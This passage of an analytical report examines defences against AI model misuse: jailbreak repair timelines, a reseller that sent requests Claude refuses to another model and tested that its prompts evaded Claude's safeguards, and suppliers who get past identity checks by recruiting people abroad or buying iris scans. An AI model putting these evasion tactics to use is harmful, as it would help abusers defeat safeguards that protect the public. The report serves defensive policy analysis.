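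If an attack needs only two requests, the same delays add one day, and hardly anyone would give up. Clymer and colleagues accept that their argument is hard to make for such attacks. In their example simulation, a universal jailbreak appeared three months before the risk passed the acceptable limit, so a developer who allowed a month for repairs would finish in time. The simulation's inputs were illustrative, though, and even a one-day repair could be too slow for a faster kind of attack.

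### No known Scan4You for prompts

No public source appears to document a paid service that tests customers' prompts against several companies' misuse classifiers and keeps the results secret. The closest known case is the reseller for life-science researchers that returned within days of its ban. It sent a competitor's model the sensitive requests that Claude would refuse. Before releasing a new version, its developer ran forbidden prompts through the service, and the test failed if any reached Claude. But these tests checked whether the service avoided Claude's safeguards, and its customers wanted answers to their requests rather than a list of classifier verdicts.

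A service that tests prompts against AI classifiers could exist without anyone having reported it, but it would struggle to offer what customers paid Scan4You for. Scan4You saved them from buying dozens of antivirus products, while someone who wants to misuse an AI model may need access to only one. Scan4You could also stop the antivirus engines from reporting customers' files. A service that tests prompts against a hosted classifier has to send them to the company that runs the classifier, so it can hide who the customer is but not what they are testing. A trade in finished jailbreaks is therefore more plausible than a trade in tests. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers buy jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to something a novice might pay.

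### Checking who is asking

Identity checks are meant to limit the supply of accounts. According to Qian, Anthropic began in April 2026 to ask some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country. It bans accounts that fail the check.

Suppliers have found ways around identity checks. Qian reports that their agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people who will complete the check in person. In an earlier, similar trade, sellers offered iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30. At $30 per account, the search with 33,000 accounts would cost $990,000 and require 33,000 willing people, so a check can be useful even if individual users can evade it. But the people whose faces the suppliers use may later find bank accounts or debts in their names, and honest users have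 to trust another company with their documents.

Some measures make accounts more expensive without identifying anybody. Okta recommends requiring a passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device, at sign-up, and had not seen passkeys in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. But Okta sells this technology, and fraudsters may not have needed to try using passkeys because few services require them at sign-up. Okta also accepts that a passkey won't stop a determined person from opening one account.

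Vetted access goes further by giving approved users answers that others can't get. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a system in which a classifier identifies the subject of an answer, and the service then checks whether the user has permission for that subject. Everyday questions need no verification. For subjects such as advanced virology, a third party confirms the user's work email address and asks the institution whether the user belongs to it. Wybitul has not tested the system and acknowledges that it would reduce privacy, create unequal access and inconvenience people when the classifier makes a mistake.

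Anthropic came to a similar conclusion after finding researchers who used Claude to study toxins that could become either painkillers or weapons. The requests alone didn't show which use was intended. But in another Anthropic case, an affiliation check might well have approved a researcher who secretly used Claude for work on dangerous bird flu strains, because they appeared to belong to a credible institution. Somebody would also have to judge the institution and the project, and an approved account would be worth more to a thief than an ordinary one.

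Stricter checks on everyone could help attackers by sending more honest users to resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes part of the demand for unofficial access to researchers in blocked regions and to students who can't afford official prices. These customers help pay for the resellers' account pools, and their harmless traffic can hide a search for a jailbreak. If a company asks for credentials only in the most dangerous subjects, fewer honest users will need a reseller. The classifier's task may also become easier, because it has to recognise advanced virology but doesn't have to infer the user's purpose.
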